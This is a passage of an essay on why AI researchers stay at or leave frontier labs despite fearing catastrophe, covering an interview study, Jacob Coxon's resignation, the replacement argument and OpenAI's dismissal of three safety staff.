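Other people may value safety research for what it does now. Fortune (2024) reported that researchers preparing for AGI had produced some of the most effective ways to stop existing chatbots from using racist language, writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. An engineer who thinks AGI is fifty years away could still work on any of these problems, so the number of people in safety jobs is a poor measure of how many fear extinction.

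Scientific interest alone may motivate some researchers. Pachocki compares the study of trained models to neuroscience, and writes that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them. He does not give curiosity as his own reason, but such puzzles would attract scientists even if AI posed no danger. Scientists do sometimes give up research that interests them because of its risks. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on a web forum in May 2026, cites the synthetic biologists who agreed to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. They had pioneered the research but could not rule out a catastrophe.

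### Building what one fears

Defence, unlike these reasons, could explain why a frightened person would make AI more capable. It is Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. He expects that people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents and to invent protection against dangers such as engineered pathogens.

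The argument is reasonable for work on defence, but much of the danger comes from other labs' models, and those labs can make the same argument about OpenAI's. If every lab trains a stronger model to defend against the others, all of them will face stronger models.

Pachocki writes that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

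He also hopes for new therapies and material abundance, and is proud of OpenAI's work on health information in ChatGPT, which people close to him have found helpful. Someone who expects large benefits has more reason to accept some risk, though most of these benefits would still come after a delay of a few years. The delay would harm people who fall ill in the meantime.

OpenAI published figures on its own acceleration alongside the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached their highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking them in January 2025. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Even so, OpenAI was speeding up the kind of research that its chief scientist thought the field should not greatly accelerate.

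### Twenty-five interviews

Individual statements can't show how often people combine such views. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022, before AI could do much of their work. Severin Field, who also ran the survey on familiarity with safety research, began new interviews in August 2025, in which researchers described AI coding tools they already used.

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. The 25 who agreed each gave a 40-to-60-minute interview about AI systems that can contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

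Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would make the other risks worse by speeding everything up, which came up in 18 interviews. Participants in 17 interviews feared that regulators, institutions or human understanding would fall behind. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

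Sixteen interviewees also expressed doubts about explosive growth, for technical reasons such as a shortage of computing power. If 20 of the 25 interviewees thought the risk severe and 16 had such doubts, at least 11 held both views. They may have thought that even gradual automation would be dangerous, or that explosive growth was doubtful but serious enough to worry about. If they had been asked to choose between "worried" and "sceptical", their answers would not have shown that they held both views.

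Many also doubted the remedies. They were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. A vague limit such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to enforce, but a precise one, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger. A researcher at a frontier lab thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another feared that a limit set now would block useful progress and look silly later. Almost everyone favoured some form of transparency, such as making labs report how much of their research was done by AI.

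The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or taken part in workshops on related subjects, and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and personal contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. They also asked participants directly how this risk compared with others. The UCL survey, which let people name any worry, found far less concern about advanced AI. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, so another reader might have classified some positions differently.

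### Labs and universities

Lab staff mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A former lab researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience. He said people inside the labs had watched one objection after another turn out to be false, and remembered how much weaker the models had been two years earlier.

Other explanations are less flattering. Participants at labs mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for labs, so lab researchers may have held their opinions before they saw any secret results. Sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate. The lab participants and the academics also differed in seniority, since six of the nine academics were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

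The interviews can't separate these causes. Interviewing researchers before they moved to a lab and again a year later would be a better test. If their timelines shortened only after the move, selection would be a poor explanation, though new colleagues could have influenced them as much as new evidence.

Secrecy could widen the gap. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to use models capable of AI research only internally, and a fifth expected labs to release them publicly. If labs kept these models internal, academics would have to judge the most relevant systems from what the labs chose to report.

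### Pay, status and colleagues

All the lab employees Field and colleagues interviewed said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work. One was impressed that company leaders raised their worries openly and encouraged staff to think about them. By contrast, a professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a doctoral student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another participant, who worked at a lab and so was describing academia from the outside, thought academics could lose funding for talking about it.

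A worried academic might therefore keep quiet, and a sceptical lab employee might learn to talk about superintelligence, which would make the divide between academics and lab employees look deeper than it is.

Researchers may be free to talk about danger without being rewarded for caution. The nonprofit Palisade Research collected video statements from current and former lab researchers, including Nanda, and some said that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge restraint. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". The Jerusalem Post also quotes Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who found before leaving in 2024 that teams were becoming more isolated and the technology's direction harder to shape.

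*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* lists lost income, damage to a career or reputation, and the loss of a visa as risks of leaving a job. Many foreign researchers in the United States would have 60 days to find another sponsor after losing their jobs. The proposal also suggests that some worried researchers stay because they feel powerless to change anything alone. These are plausible guesses, and the proposal's first step would be a survey to test them.

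Research on motives is limited. Field and colleagues asked each participant about their motivation, but none of the five parts of their results covers the answers. Most of the evidence is self-reported, and few people would tell an interviewer that they ignore a danger because the salary is good. Some may not know how much the money influences them. The researchers in the Palisade videos said that their fears were sincere and not marketing, which may well be true, but people can sincerely fear AI and still stay in their jobs for the money.

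### Jacob Coxon's resignation

People's sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their words. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other employees to rethink their work. His post had more than 150 million views within two days.

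Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still had shares in OpenAI, but someone trying to promote OpenAI would be unlikely to accuse it of gambling with people's lives.

His accusation was also narrower than the headlines. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, but he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He called the word "doom" "kind of silly", though he took the possibility of extinction seriously enough to resign. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

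Coxon's resignation shows that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right about the risk. His former colleagues may also mean what they say, even though they stayed. Hubinger publicly agreed with him the next day, said that Anthropic was trying its best, and kept his job. The Next Web described this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seemed to believe that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less worried.

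Cal Newport was less forgiving in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where he found the replies from people still building AI more shocking than the resignation. He has a point, because most professions would not respond to a 10% risk of killing everyone by carrying on carefully. Someone who stays needs to show that staying makes the outcome better.

### When the replacement argument holds

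Employees who argue that the world is safer if they stay at a lab usually rely on the replacement argument, which is that if they leave, the lab will give their job to somebody less careful. The strength of this argument depends on what the job allows either them or their likely successor to do.

Suppose the head of testing at a lab has a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous release, and her likely successor would have a 20% chance. By staying, she lowers the chance that the release goes ahead from 80% to 70%. That is a substantial benefit if the release could cause a catastrophe, so she would have a good reason to stay even if she thought the company should not exist.

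If she instead works on pretraining and has no say over releases, her caution makes little difference to what the company does with the model. If she is also better at her job than her successor would be, staying only brings the next model a little sooner. Coxon was in roughly this position, which makes his resignation easier to defend than that of someone who could veto releases.

Four conditions have to hold for the argument to work:

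- The lab would fill the post anyway, with someone about as capable.
- The successor would make worse decisions.
- The post carries enough authority for better decisions to matter.
- The employee's contribution to safety outweighs whatever they add to the lab's speed and reputation.

The first condition can hold for each employee individually without holding for all of them as a group. A lab with 500 researchers could probably replace any one of them, but it would slow down if 200 left, because it could not replace that many quickly. Each of the 200 might still be right that their own departure would change almost nothing. Even one departure from the industry can have a small effect, though, because a replacement hired from a rival leaves a vacancy there.

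*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* tries to solve this problem with a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough people at each of the leading labs did the same, so no one would have to give up a job for a purely symbolic act. A website would keep their names secret and publish the totals, so people could see how close the pledge was to taking effect.

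The plan would still need nearly every strong lab to take part. One commenter estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If so, a year's pause elsewhere would let them catch up. The organisers would also have to verify, without alerting employers, that people worked where they said they did, and the proposal has no real solution to that.

People can easily believe that they meet the second condition. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's charge that Anthropic races because it believes it is the only responsible lab. Staff at several labs could believe this about their own employer, and at most one group would be right. If all the labs speed up to keep the others from winning, the belief makes the race faster, regardless of which lab is most careful.

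Reputation matters because, as the pledge proposal suggests, the public may think the danger can't be very serious if the people who know the technology best keep working on it. Leaving can therefore be useful even if the lab fills the post the next day. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years, partly because warnings from industry are "often dismissed as hype".

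Without these conditions, the replacement argument would excuse almost anything. A chemist could use it to justify making nerve gas for a dictator who had other chemists available. Many people would refuse that job no matter what their replacement might do, because they think some acts are wrong even when refusing changes nothing. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences can also reject the argument in most cases, because the four conditions seldom all hold.

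An employee can guard against self-deception by writing down in advance which decisions they expect to influence and what the company could do that would make them leave. If the company does one of those things and the employee finds a new reason to stay, the replacement argument was probably not their real reason for staying.

Companies can also be held to their stated conditions. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns, and in late September OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than those it had released. Withholding a finished model is a precaution, but it doesn't slow research inside the lab. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down", he told Reuters.

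### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who stay at a company to improve it from inside have to be able to object without losing their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. A week later the three published a four-page letter disputing the company's reasons. The table gives their accounts, as reported in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

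| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Investigating the break-in | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
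| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

Korbak said OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave him no details. Balesni believes the company fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The letter also denied that they had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

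OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In an internal memo OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations to preserve people's ability to monitor models, keep the promise to bring in outside evaluators, and protect open discussion.

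Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations it alleges, METR declined to comment, and the former employees' evidence is mostly their own memory of conversations. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might have broken a rule that managers usually ignore, and managers might have enforced it because that employee was inconvenient. To show this, someone would need to know how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules but had not worked with outside safety groups.

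The dismissals could discourage open disagreement even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything that looks similar. Staff who deal with outside evaluators would have the most to fear, because their work requires them to share information the company would otherwise keep private. METR and Redwood Research called their investigation of the break-in "brief", and later investigators would learn less if employees answered questions more cautiously.

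So far, the evidence that this has happened comes mainly from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who wrote that current employees were afraid to speak. Others had made similar complaints before the dismissals. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and two months later Brundage complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. But they too had left or were about to leave when they spoke, and people who are content with their employer's rules have little reason to talk to journalists about them.

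Comparing open letters would be a rough test of the dismissals' effect. About 24% of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, two months before the dismissals, withheld their names. If a much larger share of OpenAI signatories withheld their names from a similar letter now, with no such change at other labs, the dismissals would be a likely cause. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because the most frightened employees wouldn't sign.
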